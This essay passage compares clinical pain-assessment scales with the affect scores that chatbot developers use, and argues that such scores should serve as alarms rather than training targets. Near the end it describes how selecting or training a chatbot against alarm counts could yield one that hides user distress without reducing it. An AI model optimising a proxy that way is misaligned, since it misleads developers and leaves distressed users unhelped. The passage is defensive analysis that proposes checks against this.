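A trial of treatment can make a drug seem to work when it doesn't. Suppose a man's PAINAD score varies between 2 and 7 from day to day, and staff give him paracetamol after a 7. His next score will probably be lower whether or not the drug works, because staff started on one of his worst days. Several scores from before and after treatment would be more convincing, as would an improvement that PAINAD does not measure, such as walking further.

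The pain score also doesn't determine the dose. ANZCA, the professional body for anaesthetists in Australia and New Zealand, advises that a pain rating should not automatically trigger a particular treatment. Ascension, an American hospital group, warns its staff that a low score on a behavioural scale does not mean mild pain.

### Clinicians who find the scales add little

Many clinicians don't routinely use observational pain scales. For *A tool doesn't add anything* (2018), De Witt Jansen, Brazil and colleagues interviewed 23 doctors and 24 nurses who had cared for people dying with advanced dementia. Only 13 of the 47 routinely used a scale. The others said the scales were limited, were hard to fit into their work, or added nothing to what they already knew.

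Nurses in Swedish nursing homes gave similar accounts in *End-of-life care for people with advanced dementia and pain*. They reported using either the Abbey scale or no scale at all, and many thought the Abbey scale inadequate. For *Physicians' and nurses' experience of using the Abbey Pain Scale (APS)*, Tegenborg, Fransson and Martinsson (2023) interviewed six doctors and six nurses about using the same scale in advanced cancer. These clinicians viewed it more favourably, finding it helpful in a difficult situation, though sometimes inaccurate.

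These small interview studies show what clinicians think, not whether their patients would be better off without the scales. Years of seeing severe pain may also have miscalibrated clinicians who trust their own judgment. The surgical guideline *Postoperative pain management in non-traumatic emergency general surgery* (2022) strongly recommends observational scales for patients who cannot communicate, while acknowledging that the scales are less reliable than self-report and that the evidence is low quality. That seems reasonable when the alternative is no systematic check.

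The sceptics' point that a score is worth collecting only if it changes what someone does still applies to AI. A carer who has known a resident for ten years may learn nothing from a total of 4, whereas an agency nurse on a first night shift may learn a lot. Chatbot developers usually know their users even less well than the nurse knows the resident, so a rough score may be more useful to them as a reason to look closer, but that does not make it accurate enough to train on.

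### From the ward to the developer

Each clinical step suggests a choice for developers. Some of these choices have evidence behind them, but others are only proposals.

| Clinical practice | Choice for a developer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the person | Ask a random sample of users how they feel, after a conversation and again weeks later | Trials of chatbots have done this; using the answers to decide when to stop training is a proposal |
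| Look for likely causes | Examine what happened before the reaction, including the topic and the user's earlier mood | Meta's team found that both distorted its thumbs-up predictor; a general method is a proposal |
| Observe | Use affect scores as alarms or to compare versions | Researchers have tested detection much more than whether alarms help people |
| Ask those who know the person | Let carers, parents or teachers describe individual signs | Clinicians do this; using the descriptions to correct an AI's reward is a proposal |
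| Try a treatment and reassess | Randomly assign users to a changed version and measure outcomes that are not in the reward | Kirk and colleagues did this over four weeks |
| Do not let the score set the dose | Give the affect score a small weight, or none | Heavy weights caused problems in some systems; no safe weight applies to all |

The simplest step for developers to copy is asking the user. The question should be neutral, because "Did that help you feel better?" invites a yes. Saravanan and colleagues warn that leading questions can change what patients report, and that silence or refusal is not evidence for or against pain. By the same reasoning, a developer should not count a user who ignores a survey as satisfied.

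Random assignment also avoids the problem of the man who started paracetamol on a bad day. If a developer changes a chatbot's behaviour only for users who seemed miserable last week, many will seem happier this week anyway. If the developer instead changes it for a random half of those users, comparing the two halves shows how much of the improvement comes from the change.

Saravanan and colleagues propose a similar process for language models in pain care. A model could gather notes from nurses, relatives and medical records, show where they disagree, and prompt a clinician to examine the patient. It would not diagnose pain or choose a treatment. If a patient said, "I stopped gardening", the model could suggest a neutral follow-up question, since the cause might be pain, tiredness, depression or a practical problem such as a broken gate.

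They describe five of their seven proposed uses as conceptual and cite only indirect or related evidence for the other two. They also warn that a fluent summary could make a detector's mistake sound more certain than the detector's own output. The written reasoning behind a simulated user's emotion score carries the same risk.

### Alarms instead of targets

An affect score used as an alarm starts an inquiry. If a chatbot's detector picks up possible despair, the chatbot might ask how the user is, offer a way to reach a person, or queue the conversation for review. The developer then acts on what the inquiry finds, not on the score. A false alarm usually does no more harm than an unnecessary question, provided the system does not learn to avoid whatever set it off.

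Experts seem readier to accept automatic pain assessment as a support for staff than as a way to improve treatment. Cascella, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Expert consensus on feasibility and application of automatic pain assessment*, asked 26 pain specialists to rate ten statements. At least three quarters agreed that such systems could support staff and monitor pain in real time. The panel did not reach that level of agreement on whether the systems would improve treatment. In a separate survey of 628 health workers, mostly doctors, the highest-rated benefit was avoiding too much or too little pain relief in patients who have trouble communicating. These health workers thus hoped for more from the technology than the specialists were prepared to endorse. IASP, like the specialists, gives automatic detection a supporting role, describing it as a possible complement to a human caregiver.

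The best threshold for an alarm depends on the response it triggers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations in a day involve serious distress. A strict setting might catch 35 of them and raise 50 false alarms, while a loose one might catch 90 and raise 990. If the response is a gentle question, the loose setting is probably better. If the response is a call to the user's family, 990 false alarms would be intolerable. Lautenbacher and colleagues complained that FaceReader missed many pain-related movements while raising relatively few false alarms, which is the wrong balance for a screening device whose alerts a nurse would check.

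Saravanan and colleagues point out that alerts may add little when no clinician is available to respond, and that too many alerts tire staff and take time from patients. Similarly, a developer who can review 200 conversations a day gains little from 1,080 alarms unless the chatbot can handle most of them by asking the user a question. Reviewers could review the most worrying cases first, along with a few chosen at random to check whether the ranking works.

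An alarm can become a target even if it isn't part of the reward. A developer who tests 50 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the fewest alarms is doing best-of-50 selection on the affect score. That version may upset fewer people, or it may be unusually good at keeping upset people polite. Penalising the chatbot for each alarm during training would create the same problem faster.

To tell whether a fall in alarms means less distress or more missed cases, the developer has to question some users who did not set off the alarm. Suppose alarms fall by half after an update, but the share of unflagged users who report serious distress in a private survey rises from 1% to 3%. If only about 1 conversation in 100 sets off an alarm, these results would suggest that the detector is missing more people, not that fewer people are distressed.
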